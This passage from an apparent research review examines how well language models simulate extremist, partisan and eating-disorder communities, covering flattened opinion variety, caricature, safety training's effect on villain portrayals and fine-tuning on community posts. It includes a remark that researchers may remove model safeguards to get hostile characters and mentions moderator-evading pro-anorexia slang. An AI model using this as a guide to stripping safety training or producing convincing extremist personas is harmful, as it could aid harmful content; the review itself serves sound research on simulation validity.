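Measuring flattening takes a large sample of real people, and no extremist community has provided one, so the evidence comes from surveys of the general population. An early study by Bisbee and colleagues, as summarized by Neruda and colleagues, found that simulated averages could match the real ones, but the simulated answers varied much less. Nearly half of the estimated links between people's characteristics and their opinions differed significantly from those in the human data, and a third of those ran in the opposite direction.

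In November 2026, two larger audits attributed the problem to how strongly models rely on the persona. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in a survey of 28 European countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each respondent. Among the real participants, these attributes accounted for 19% of the variation in answers. In the simulated data, the variation they accounted for was equal to 62% of the total human variation with Gemini and 47% with GPT-5-mini, or 3.2 and 2.4 times the amount they accounted for among real participants.

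The models gave the typical answer for a kind of person. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the average expected for people with the same profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the individual behind the persona. The simulated answers were also simpler, taking about five independent patterns to describe across all 15 questions, compared with nearly ten for the real answers.

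Running the same persona repeatedly doesn't solve this, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that the persona doesn't explain. A researcher who ran one description of a forum member a hundred times would therefore get close to the same answers each time, rather than the range that a hundred members would give. This is a serious limitation for research on extremism, where the important differences are often between people who have similar descriptions.

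Models can also misrepresent the differences between groups. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, gave eleven downloadable models the demographic records of about 2,500 participants in two US surveys, along with eight of each person's earlier answers. They examined every pair of groups that reliably differed by at least 5 percentage points on a question. The typical model missed 55% of these differences, and the differences it produced were about a fifth of the real size. When its answers did show a clear difference, the direction was wrong about one time in nine. A statistical model trained on other participants' answers missed only 19% of the differences.

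Wang, Shan and Ku use "flattening" to mean this shrinking of differences between groups, whereas Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson used it in 2025 to mean the loss of variety within a group. A simulation can make either mistake without the other. A model might get incels' average view right but remove all disagreement among them, or keep their disagreements but make them, on average, too much like other young men.

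The errors were much larger for opinions than for circumstances. On one survey, the typical model reproduced 76% of group differences in circumstances such as debts and savings, but only 22% of differences in attitudes. The models were least accurate about differences by religion and ethnic origin. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted the reverse. Larger models did better, but even the best, including commercial ones, reproduced only about 60% of the differences on that survey.

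A further experiment shows why reproducing a known difference between groups is weak evidence that a model understands them. Wang and colleagues prompted a model with each person's own earlier answers but someone else's demographic record. Among real people, those earning $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks or similar investments than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. The simulated answers differed by 51 points when grouped by the income in the prompt and by 2 points when grouped by the person's actual income, so the model was following the income label. A "jihadist" label may likewise outweigh a real member's posts in the same prompt, though nobody has run this swap on extremist personas.

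Party labels produce the opposite error. Bang and colleagues found that simulated Democrats and Republicans disagreed 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as real ones, depending on the model and survey. Opinions within each party were also too uniform, with a spread of answers that was 41% of the human level for GPT-6.1-Sol and between 56% and 91% for the other two models. A label can therefore make a group look too distinctive or not distinctive enough. These studies don't show which would happen with an extremist community, because their participants were ordinary Americans and Europeans. Some of the groups were small, but none was a sample of people with extreme views.

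### Attempts to restore the variety

Adding detail to the persona helps less than one might expect. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the typical model reproduced 42% of group differences when given a real person's full demographic record, up from 23%. But personas with nine made-up facts instead of four gave worse estimates for the population and its subgroups than no persona at all. Suchecki and Florès warn that more detail may make answers more predictable without recovering what is particular to the individual.

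Another approach is to train the model on some of the real answers. Holtdirk and colleagues did this with small models that had overstated support for the Left and predicted almost no non-voters. After training on a random part of the German survey, the models closely matched the real vote shares. Training only on students, who are unlike the electorate, still worked better than using GPT-4o without such training. But the method stopped helping when the training data came from just 43 people, all unemployed, and many studies of extremists have fewer participants than that.

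Bang and colleagues tried to restore variety without using any individual's survey answers. They started from Philip Converse's old finding in political science that most citizens form opinions issue by issue and only politically engaged people hold consistent ideologies. With standard personas, models answer as though everyone held a consistent ideology. Their method changes this in four steps.

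1. *Predispositions.* Each persona receives a level of political engagement, a ranking of six broad values as more or less important, and a set of issues on which it departs from its party's line. Highly engaged personas never depart from it, and those with little interest in politics often do.
2. *Answers.* The model reads the persona and gives a probability for each possible answer.
3. *Sharpening.* A program raises each probability to the power 1/0.15 and rescales the results to add up to 1. This turns a 60–40 preference into about 94–6, so that the persona gives the same answer when asked again.
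4. *Calibration.* The program shifts the answers until the totals for each party match those in a real survey.

The departures from the party line are random but stay fixed for each persona, so they add variety without making the persona inconsistent. With one open model, ordinary personas' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.73 times as correlated as real people's. The new method reduced this ratio to 1.10, close to the 1.06 between two samples of real people, and the personas were 95% as consistent as humans over time. Some excess error remained, and the improvement was only partial on GPT-6.1-Sol.

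Applying this repair to an extremist community would be difficult. The last step requires reliable survey totals for the group, which rarely exist. The first step requires knowing how members differ from the group's official line, and the method's assumptions about this come from research on American voters. Converse's finding suggests that the usual error might matter less here. If members of an extremist community are highly engaged, they may be more consistent than ordinary voters, and a persona that follows the official line on every issue could be fairly accurate for the most committed among them. It would be less accurate for newcomers, doubters and people who joined for companionship. Without data on how many of each kind of member a community has, adding variety to its simulated members could make them less realistic.

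## Why do simulated extremists come out too mild in some tests and exaggerated in others?

A model playing someone with objectionable or strongly partisan views may tone the person down, or it may produce a caricature who constantly displays the trait most associated with such people. The same model can make both mistakes about the same person, depending on the prompt. None of the experiments described here used real members of extremist communities. The evidence for mildness comes mostly from simulations of fictional villains, and the evidence for exaggeration comes mostly from simulations of ordinary American partisans.

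### Villains who shout instead of scheming

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked leading models of that year to play 800 characters from fiction, with 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it the character's profile and a scene to continue. A second model then acted as judge, listing every action or line that didn't fit the character and rating each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

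S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of those ratings, Dₘ is the worst single one and T is the number of times the character speaks. For example, a character who speaks four times and makes two slips, rated 3 and 1, scores 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop occurs between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, who put themselves first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. The drop from egoists to villains is only another 0.09, so the models' difficulty seems to start with selfishness, well before cruelty. The total drop of 0.59 is also modest, equivalent to about one extra minor slip per character if the dialogues were equally long.

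Asking models to reason before answering didn't help, and neither did changing the prompt from "You are" the character to "You are playing" the character. Among villains' negative traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness were associated with the largest deductions. Yi and colleagues conclude that safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness, interferes with portraying villains. But in their own data, the 23 villains described as "loyal" lost more points than the deceitful ones, which that explanation doesn't easily account for.

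In the benchmark, the weaker portrayals of villains had too little guile and too much open aggression, so "too mild" describes only part of the error. In one scene, a cunning queen tries to talk and charm her way into a rival king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6, the model with the best villain score, wrote a tense battle of wits. Models did well with Francis Begbie, the impulsive brawler in *Trainspotting*. If the same holds for extremists, a model will imitate an angry forum poster better than a recruiter who spends weeks winning a lonely teenager's trust.

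That assumption is doubtful because novelists often write villains to be recognized as villains, while real extremists seldom think of themselves that way. Many would describe themselves as loyal and self-sacrificing defenders of their own people. The benchmark also uses models both to assign the moral levels and to judge the acting, and it gives no score for human writers, who may also find manipulative characters harder to portray.

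Models show a similar reluctance in everyday roles. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a role's interests conflicted with ethics, such as a trade compliance officer deciding whether to report a small violation that would delay an urgent shipment. Twelve of the 17 sided with ethics more often than with the role. The share of decisions that favored the role ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1, and harder dilemmas made little difference. But the team created each role's values by writing the opposite of the ethical ones. Plenty of real compliance officers would report the violation, so these results show which side models favor but are weak evidence of how accurately they portray the role.

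### Partisans who become caricatures

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as a portrayal that sets its subject apart from other people and exaggerates the features that do so. When GPT-4 was asked to comment on computers and electronics as a "person", it discussed the topic, but when asked to comment as a nonbinary person, it wrote mainly about identity and activism.

Their measure compares a simulation with the model's own defaults, in three steps.

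1. *Defaults.* The model writes about the topic as an unspecified person, and then writes as the persona with no topic given.
2. *Difference.* A program tries to tell the persona's comments on the topic from the unspecified person's. If it can't, there is no caricature.
3. *Exaggeration.* A score places the persona's comments on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 they resemble an unspecified person discussing the topic, and at 1 they resemble the persona talking about nothing in particular.

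A simulated incel who answers a question about laptops with a complaint about women would score close to 1 for caricature. GPT-4 was most prone to caricature when it played political or marginalized groups, and when the topic was broad and uncontroversial. Because the measure needs no human data, researchers can apply it to groups that nobody can survey, but it can't show how often real members bring unrelated subjects back to their cause. On some single-issue forums, they may do so constantly.

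*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated replies with real ones from 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 US presidential election. Six models simulated each person by replying to the same posts that person had replied to. One version of the prompt gave only the user's political leaning, as a number from −1 (Democratic) to +1 (Republican). The other gave the user's name, biography and 30 past tweets, without stating the leaning. An automated classifier then labeled every real and simulated reply as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

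When given only the number, most models were too mild. About 45% of DeepSeek's replies on behalf of Republican users were pro-Republican, and this rose to 95% when the model also had the past tweets. For users whose own posts were politically neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%, so the model wrote mostly partisan replies for people who weren't partisan.

A figure of 95% can be too high, because real partisans don't campaign in every reply. To allow for this, Nudo and colleagues compared how closely the simulated and the real replies matched the user's general leaning, counting a neutral reply from a partisan as half a miss. If half of a Republican's replies are neutral and half are pro-Republican, the user scores 0.75, and a simulation that scores 1 exaggerates the user's partisanship. When given past tweets, the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models matched the leaning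 more closely than the users themselves did. The researchers call the tendency to amplify a person's most noticeable traits "generative exaggeration", and they found it in simulations of both sides, but more strongly for right-leaning users.

The models also exaggerated tone and style. About 5% of the real replies were toxic, meaning rude enough that someone might leave the discussion. Simulations given only a political leaning produced very few toxic replies, but Google's models exceeded the human rate once they had the user's past tweets. Most models' replies were also more toxic than the typical tweet among the 30 they had just read, so they weren't simply copying the user's usual manner. In human tweets, 13% contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, but over 49% of Mistral's replies contained them. The rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common in DeepSeek's tweets as in real ones, and some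 campaign hashtags, including #MAGA, were up to 10 to 15 times as common.

The larger Gemini model was an exception. It was already quite partisan when given only the user's leaning, and with past tweets it came closest to the real users' politics. The study covers single replies about one American election, and its classifiers may be biased. It is still the strongest evidence of exaggeration because each simulated reply can be compared with a real one written by the person being simulated.

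### What safety training changes

Yi and colleagues inferred the effect of safety training from a ranking in which Claude models, known for strict safeguards, did worse at playing villains than their general ability would suggest. But Claude models differ from the others in many ways besides safety training. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect directly in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* by comparing versions of OLMo 3.1 from before and after preference training, the part of safety training in which a model learns from preferred answers. Both versions had already learned to follow instructions. Each played characters in scenes with either mostly moral or mostly immoral casts, and GPT-4o judged how closely each version kept to the characters' profiles.

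| Fidelity to the character | Moral casts | Immoral casts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.88 | 13.44 | 2.44 |
| After preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 | 9.66 |

Before safety training, the difference in fidelity between immoral and moral casts was too small to distinguish from chance. The training nearly halved fidelity for immoral casts and slightly improved it for moral ones. This is the best evidence that safety training makes portrayals of bad characters less faithful, though it comes from one model and one judge.

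Another experiment supports the view that immorality itself makes characters harder to simulate. Jun and colleagues rewrote moral characters' profiles to make them immoral but kept their basic personal details, and the scores dropped sharply. Reversing only the characters' motives caused about half the drop. Across five models, fidelity fell fastest as casts included more characters with immoral goals and values, while traits such as extraversion held up. A simulated extremist might therefore have a convincing temperament but the wrong aims.

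Some of the problem exists before preference training. Immoral casts already scored 4.5 points lower before that stage and 7.6 points lower after it, averaged over all three of the judge's criteria, which also included storytelling and how human the characters seemed. Jun and colleagues suggest that conflict and manipulation may be harder to write.

On real survey and experimental data, the effect of safety training depends on how much people agree. *SimBench* (2025) tested models on 20 collections of human answers, using a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing that people split evenly among the options. It compared the base and assistant versions of 13 models. On questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, the extra training improved the score by up to 40 points. The improvement shrank steadily as human answers became more divided (a correlation of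 −0.94), and on the most divisive questions the training made the simulation worse.

One plausible reason is that a base model learns to reproduce the range of things people write, while later training rewards it for finding a single good answer. *SimBench* splits the overall effect of this later training into a loss of 1.7 points from reduced variety and a gain of 6.5 points from everything else, probably better instruction-following. This suggests that an assistant model may simulate an extremist community better on doctrines all members share, while a base model may do better on questions that divide them.

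On questionnaires about conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others for gain, even the best models often scored worse than a guess that spreads answers equally across the options. *SimBench* also links this to safety training, but that is an inference, and the scores don't show whether the models' answers were too mild or too extreme. GPT-4.1 scored unusually well (61.9) on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, so models don't fail on every attitude that developers might want to discourage.

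Other comparisons of models before and after training give mixed results because they measure different things. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) found that all four models it tested wrote less toxic text after instruction training. Pagan and colleagues studied replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and found that a detection program had more trouble telling base models from people than telling assistant versions from people. Toxicity was among the best clues on all three platforms. But *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) found that trained models kept to their assigned personas much better than base models. One version of Llama 3 improved from 0.41 to 0.65 on a measure of how accurately its sentences fit the persona.

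These findings are compatible, because learning to follow instructions helps with almost any persona. The OLMo experiment isolates the later stage of preference training, during which fidelity to immoral characters fell sharply. Researchers who need hostile characters can therefore reasonably remove safeguards while keeping the model's ability to follow instructions, and a simulation of the fringe discussion site Voat used a model without safety training. Removing safeguards won't necessarily prevent exaggeration. Training that favors one best answer could also lead a model to choose the most typical Republican reply every time, but this is a guess, because Nudo and colleagues didn't compare models before and after such training.

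### Prompts that stress the defining trait

The wording of a persona has a large effect on exaggeration. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos measured this directly in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (October 2026), using personas built from real participants in a 2020 US election survey. Each persona included demographic facts, interests, a general ideology and the problems the person considered important, along with three kinds of explicitly partisan statement: whom the person loved and hated, which party they identified with, and how they had voted. The researchers then removed the three kinds of partisan statement one after another.

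Small changes in how the same people were described made the same model's simulated partisans exaggerated, accurate or too mild. The main measure was how much more warmly people rated their own party than the other one, on a scale from 0 to 100. With full personas, the simulated gap was 15 points larger than the real participants' gap. The gap matched the survey when the statements about love and hate were removed, and was too small when party identity and past vote were removed as well.

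The love and hate statements came from the survey. If a participant rated someone 90 or more, the persona included the statement "You love" that person, and a rating of 10 or less became "You hate". Michailidis and colleagues point out that a survey makes people take a position on every question, even those they don't care about, and that a persona turns each answer into a standing instruction. They suggest that the statements' prominence in the prompt, which they call salience, explains the exaggeration. Their experiment shows that the statements cause the exaggeration, but doesn't establish why.

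With the love and hate statements removed, every simulated Democrat still described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the simulated Republicans said the same of Democrats. These judgments softened only after the party label was removed. The survey had no matching question, so the human figure is unknown. After all three kinds of statement had been removed, 46% of Democratic personas and 22% of Republican ones said they would follow a member of the other party online. The real rates in a study of Twitter users who followed politicians in 2012 were 33% and 20%, and no version of the persona matched all the benchmarks.

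Adding harmless detail to the description didn't help either. The team told half the personas that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it, and political hostility stayed the same. As the partisan statements disappeared, soccer began to divide the personas, though never as much as politics had. This fits the idea that whatever stands out in a prompt dominates the response, but it also suggests that a political label has more influence than an ordinary preference. One sentence about soccer is a weak test, though, and a long, varied life story might have more effect.

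The results from X seem to contradict this account, because the prompt that contained only the defining trait gave mild replies and the richer prompt gave caricatures. The content of the prompts probably explains this. The first prompt gave the trait as a number between −1 and +1, which is a much weaker cue than "You hate Donald Trump". The 30 tweets in the richer prompt all came from a collection of posts about the election, so the model saw the user discussing only politics. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that users' general tweet histories might have led to different results, but nobody has tested this on the same users.

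The danger is greater for extremist communities, because researchers usually find their members through the trait that defines them. An archive of an incel forum, for example, contains only what members said there. A model that reads 30 of these posts will learn how a member talks on the forum, and may then apply that manner to every situation. The result could be a fairly accurate simulation of the forum but a badly wrong prediction of how the same man would respond to his sister, a counselor or a warning from a moderator.

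The choice of model matters too, as it did for simulated AfD voters. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compared the political contacts of simulated people with those survey participants reported, and found that the errors varied in size and direction between models and prompts.

### Text by extremists and text about them

The training data may also contribute. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that patterns that are rare in the training data stay rare in the output. If the data covered jihadists mainly through news reports, a model might reproduce the threats and slogans that reporters quote and miss the everyday talk that fills most of a real channel. Simulated extremists would then be exaggerated because journalists select the most striking material.

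The text used to train language models includes some extremist writing. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of about 3 trillion tokens of English text built for early OLMo models. They used several language models to flag documents that met one of three definitions of extremism, including Berger's and the British government's, and another model to recheck them. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the flagged texts closely.

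| What the 30 texts were | Number |
|---|---|
| Extremist (nine right-wing, one left-wing) | 10 |
| Hate speech without an extremist narrative | 6 |
| News about extremists or terrorism | 4 |
| Violent or highly partisan, but not extremist | 4 |
| Impossible to judge without local context | 4 |
| Text that makes extreme ideas seem normal | 1 |
| Harmless | 1 |

From this they estimate that at least 1 document in 2,000 contains extremist narratives or hate speech. This is a lower bound because nobody could recheck the documents that the models had not flagged. Dolma has about 5 billion documents apart from computer code, so even if the estimate were ten times too high, hundreds of thousands of them would contain such material.

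These numbers rule out the simplest version of the theory, in which models know about right-wing extremists only from what other people write about them. But they don't give the ratio of text by extremists to text about them. The search looked for extremist speech, so the filter flagged the four news stories by mistake and would not have flagged most reporting on extremism. Measuring the ratio would require a separate search for news, scholarship and fiction about extremists.

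None of the 30 texts was jihadist propaganda, and only one was even a news story about jihadists. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms remove jihadist propaganda more strictly because governments list the groups as terrorist organizations. The sample is too small to prove that such material is absent, since it could make up nearly a tenth of the flagged documents and still not appear among 30 texts. Much of it is also in Arabic and other languages that an English collection leaves out. If the shortage is real, a model relies more on secondhand material to simulate a jihadist than to simulate a white nationalist, and its jihadist would be more likely to sound like one described in a news report.

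This is the least tested of the proposed causes. Nikolaev and Mattheis examined documents, not the behavior of models trained on them. The surplus of campaign hashtags on X would fit the theory, but Nudo and colleagues attribute it to slogans and labels gaining extra weight in training because they are good predictors of the words around them. They didn't test that explanation either. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text by and about the same group, then compare the models' output with the group's own posts.

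## Does training a model on a community's own posts make it more faithful?

Fine-tuning a model on a community's own posts might correct some of the errors that prompting produces. In most studies that compare the two methods, the fine-tuned model's text resembles the community's more closely. There is much less evidence that its answers match the members' opinions.

### Early models of partisans and forum users

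Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *COMMUNITYLM*, tested the idea on the two main US parties. They collected tweets from people who followed several politicians of one party and none of the other, then trained one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 4.7 million tweets from each side. The tweets ended on April 10, 2020, when a national survey began asking Americans to rate 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 to 100.

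To test what each model had learned, the team had it complete phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a program scored each completion as positive, neutral or negative. The team predicted that the party whose model had the higher average score would like the person or group more. These predictions matched the survey on 97.3% of the items.

Simpler methods did almost as well. Searching the same tweets for each name and averaging their tone got 28 out of 30 right, and so did GPT-3 when prompted to answer as a Democrat or a Republican. Always guessing "Democrats" would have got 21 right. The test also measured only the direction of the difference between the parties, so a model that greatly exaggerated their hostility to each other could still have had a perfect score. About two-thirds of the tuned models' completions that the team checked were copies of training tweets, so the method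 works more like a search engine than it first appears.

Two large parties are also an unusually easy case. They supply millions of posts and thousands of survey participants, and they disagree about nearly every item on the list. A fringe community may have only a few thousand usable posts and no survey. It may also differ from neighboring groups in ways that a choice between two sides can't capture.

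In *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies* (2023), He, Guo and colleagues used the same tweets to train one larger model, Llama 2, to write as a liberal or a conservative on request. They compared its output with real tweets on the pandemic, abortion and issues before Congress. Training brought the mix of moral language closer to that of the real tweets in all 22 comparisons, and the mix of emotions closer in 20 of 22. But it brought the mix of stances (for, against or neutral) closer in only 15 of 32.

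One reason may be that a community's positions change faster than its tone. The training tweets ended in April 2020. After training, the model's stances matched the real tweets better in nine of ten comparisons on the pandemic, but in only two of ten on abortion, where the real tweets came from 2022. The emotions it expressed about abortion still matched better.

*Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (Wald and Pfahler, 2023) was the first of these studies to include a fringe community. Wald and Pfahler trained copies of a small model on six collections of posts, including one from r/NoNewNormal, a group opposed to pandemic restrictions that Reddit later banned. They then asked each copy questions about 15 social groups and scored the tone of the replies from −1 to 1. Training on NoNewNormal posts lowered the model's average score from 0.30 to 0.12 for Christians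 and from 0.24 to −0.03 for Jews, which more than doubled the gap between the two groups.

That shows a model picking up a difference from a forum's posts, but Wald and Pfahler had no data on members' own views to compare it with. They also warn that the scoring programs are unreliable because they count "poor" as negative and "gay" as toxic whatever the sentence means. More usefully for anyone building such a model, they found that after more than two passes through the data, models tended to write only about the forum's favorite topics, whatever the question. Too much training can therefore produce the same kind of caricature as a heavy-handed prompt.

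### Six communities concerned with food and weight

Chu, He and colleagues (2024) report the fullest test on a dangerous fringe community in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*. They wanted to screen pro-anorexia communities on Twitter for eating disorders, but thought giving members a questionnaire would be impractical and possibly unethical, so they trained models on the members' tweets and questioned the models instead.

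1. *Finding communities.* The team collected 2.6 million tweets from 557,000 users with search terms about dieting and eating disorders. A program grouped users who often retweeted one another. GPT-4 summarized a sample of each large group's tweets, and the team merged similar groups into six communities.
2. *Selecting posts.* They removed retweets, comments, links, hashtags and emojis. From what remained, they kept up to 10,000 tweets per community, choosing the ones that another language model found most predictable.
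3. *Tuning.* They trained a separate copy of Llama 3 on each community's tweets, along with 52,000 general examples so that it could still follow instructions.
4. *Generating.* Each copy wrote 1,000 tweets on each of 27 topics, such as fasting. The team deleted any that closely resembled a training tweet.
5. *Comparing.* For comparison, an untuned Llama 3 wrote about the same topics after reading 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt.

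The team also trained a classifier to recognize which of the six communities a tweet came from. It correctly identified the community for 74% of real tweets. On generated tweets, its F1 score was 0.53 for the tuned models and 0.40 for the prompted one, compared with about 0.17 for random guessing. Tuning therefore preserved more of what distinguishes the communities, although much was still missing. Some of the drop between real and generated tweets comes from the study's design, because every model wrote about the same 27 topics and the classifier could no longer rely on subject matter.

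A second measure was the distance in meaning between generated and real tweets, where lower is better.

| Community | Prompted | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-eating-disorder | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Body image | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| Keto and diet | 1.19 | 0.50 |
| Critics of eating-disorder Twitter | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 1.11 | 0.82 |
| Weight-loss drugs | 0.90 | 1.99 |

Tuning brought the model closer to five communities but more than doubled its distance from the sixth, the weight-loss-drug community. Chu and colleagues don't explain this, but missing drug names may be part of the reason. According to their appendix, none of the 10,000 training tweets for that community contained "Ozempic" or "Wegovy", the drugs it mostly discussed. They note that such terms usually appeared in hashtags, which they had deleted. The example they print from this community's training data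 reads like an advertisement for keto diet pills. The missing names can't be the whole explanation, though, because the other communities' training tweets hardly mentioned the 27 topics either.

An expert on eating disorders in social media then compared 300 pairs of generated tweets and chose the tuned model's tweet as the better match for the community in 248. This preference is clear, but it comes from one person. The pairs also contained no real tweets, so the result doesn't show whether either method was good. Two other experts looked for harmful content in 360 real and generated tweets. They agreed on a category of harm for only 41, or about two for each combination of community and source, which is too few to compare the methods.

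The comparison also favored the tuned models, which were trained on up to 10,000 complete tweets, while the prompted model was given 250, each cut off after 20 tokens. Some of the advantage may come from this extra text, in which case it would shrink if the prompt contained more of the community's writing.

*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026), a later study of similar communities, also supports tuning. It covers eating-disorder groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and Russian-language groups documenting a conflict. Ordinary tuning made a small model's replies more relevant but often repetitive, while putting examples in the prompt produced generic text. The paper proposes a third method, which finds past conversations similar to each new one, checks which of two possible replies is closer to those the community usually accepted, and trains the model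 on these preferences. In comparisons judged by other language models, the resulting replies beat those from prompting 60% to 66% of the time and those from ordinary tuning 54% to 58% of the time.

### A questionnaire for the tuned models

Chu and colleagues gave their six tuned models a standard screening questionnaire for eating disorders. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the team kept the most common answer. Five of the questions measure concern about weight on a scale from 0 to 100.

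| Community | Concern about weight |
|---|---|
| Pro-eating-disorder | 45.0 |
| Keto and diet | 33.3 |
| Weight-loss drugs | 16.7 |
| Body image | 15.0 |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 13.3 |
| Critics of eating-disorder Twitter | 13.3 |

The ranking looks plausible, but nobody checked it against answers from members, and someone who knew only the communities' names could have guessed most of it. The individual answers in the appendix are less convincing. The pro-eating-disorder model's answers described someone who worried about their weight "a little less than other people", only sometimes felt fat and had last dieted about six months earlier. Real members of this community exchanged fasting tips and pictures of extreme thinness.

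All 30 of the most common answers on the scale were among the first three options. Since the options run from least to most concerned, a model that tends to pick early letters would make every community look healthier than it is. Running the questionnaire again with the options reversed would test for this tendency.

Some of the reported results also conflict with the models' answers. The answer from the model of the critics was moderate fear of gaining three pounds, which the screening rules count as a sign of risk, but the results don't record that sign. Three models gave identical answers about vomiting, laxatives, excessive exercise and fasting, yet the results mark only the keto model as high-risk on the fourth criterion, which covers these behaviors. The recorded answers are letters, although the question is how many times the person has done each thing. These may be slips in preparing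 the tables, but they make the results on that criterion impossible to interpret.

Even correct answers would describe only one typical member. Reducing 50 answers to the most common one removes any disagreement between them, so the method can't estimate what share of a community is at risk. That matters if a platform uses the score to decide how to treat the whole community. A reasonable first check would be to survey volunteers from a less vulnerable community, such as the keto dieters, and compare their answers with the model's.

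### Whose posts the model learns from

Selecting predictable posts may have removed some of the most distinctive language. The program that selected them was trained on ordinary English tweets, so it would tend to score posts with unusual spellings and new slang as less predictable. Members of these communities use such language partly to get past moderators. For example, one of the team's search terms was "m34nspo", a disguised spelling of "meanspo", meaning insults intended to motivate someone to lose weight.

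Before cleaning, the dataset contained about a million tweets from the user groups that made up the pro-eating-disorder community. Of the 10,000 that remained, no more than 33 contained any of the 27 topic terms, and none contained "meanspo". Two of the four groups wrote in Spanish or Portuguese, which would also be hard for a program trained on English to predict. Chu and colleagues treat the lack of topic terms as an advantage, since the models couldn't have copied their tweets about those topics. But it also means the training data contained little of the vocabulary a moderator would most want to understand. Deleting hashtags also removed some of this vocabulary, and no one has measured how much each step removed. Training a second model on randomly chosen posts would show whether the selection mattered.

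The people behind the posts are also a selected group. Jiang and colleagues included only users who had posted at least ten original tweets. Chu and colleagues kept only the 20 largest retweet groups, which contained 222,000 of the 557,000 users in their data. *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026) kept only Reddit users with at least ten comments spread over two or more communities. Requiring activity in a second community would exclude members of an extremist forum who post nowhere else, and they may be among the most committed.

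Ordinary fine-tuning gives every post the same weight, so the most prolific members have the most influence and people who only read have none. Suppose 100 members of a forum post and 900 only read, and that 60% of the posters approve of violence but only 10% of the readers do. Overall, 15% of members approve, but a model that reproduced the posts perfectly would put the figure at 60%. The error could go the other way if members with the most extreme views stay quiet to avoid attention.

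In the partisan study, for example, both tuned models rated Andrew Yang, a minor candidate for the 2020 Democratic nomination, among the most popular public figures. The keyword search also ranked him first among Democrats and third among Republicans, so the distortion came from the tweets, not the training. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to the kind of people who use Twitter.

Limiting the number of posts per member would reduce the influence of the most prolific members. It wouldn't add posts from silent or former members, whom Gerard and Volkova also list as missing from their data. They advise against relying on their method for communities that are small, polarized, fast-changing or harmful, which describes most extremist forums.

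### Predicting one person's next comment

A model of a community can sound right on average and still be wrong about each member. Schwager and colleagues compared tuned and untuned models on the harder task of predicting an individual user's next reply. They trained three small models on replies from 3,800 users per language and tested them on 650 other people. The table shows how much the predictions of one model, Llama 3.1, differed in meaning from the real English replies, so lower scores are better.

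| What the model received | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Only the post to answer | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| A written profile of the user | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| The user's past replies | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 |

A tuned model given no information about the user did slightly better than an untuned one given the person's past replies. Training therefore mostly taught the model how people on X reply in general. Information about the individual still helped, but it only improved the score from 0.418 to 0.397 (lower is better). Past replies were more useful than a written profile, and the profile added almost nothing once a tuned model had the replies. A researcher who has a forum member's real posts should use those before writing a description of the member.

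The tuned model also made some bad predictions, even though it improved slightly on average. When someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email, the real user replied with a laughing emoji and "Story of my life." The untuned model wrote "That is annoying." The tuned model wrote "You should be grateful you have a job." It had learned the combative tone of political replies on X and used it where the user was being friendly.

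The benefits depended heavily on language. In German, tuning made the length and wording more realistic but hardly changed how well the meaning matched. In Luxembourgish, which these models know poorly, the meaning matched less well for all three models, even though the length became more realistic. Schwager and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to much larger models. Still, when researchers simulate jihadist or other extremist groups that write in languages with little training text, a tuned model might look more authentic to someone who doesn't read the language well while misrepresenting what members mean.

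### When tuning beats prompting

Tuning most clearly helps a model reproduce a community's language. It works best when the community has many posts in a language the model already handles well, and when the training is short enough that the model still responds to the question. Personality may be harder to train than a community's style. Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, found that two small models tuned on posts labeled by personality were no better at playing different personalities than the same models given only a prompt, though their three judges often disagreed.

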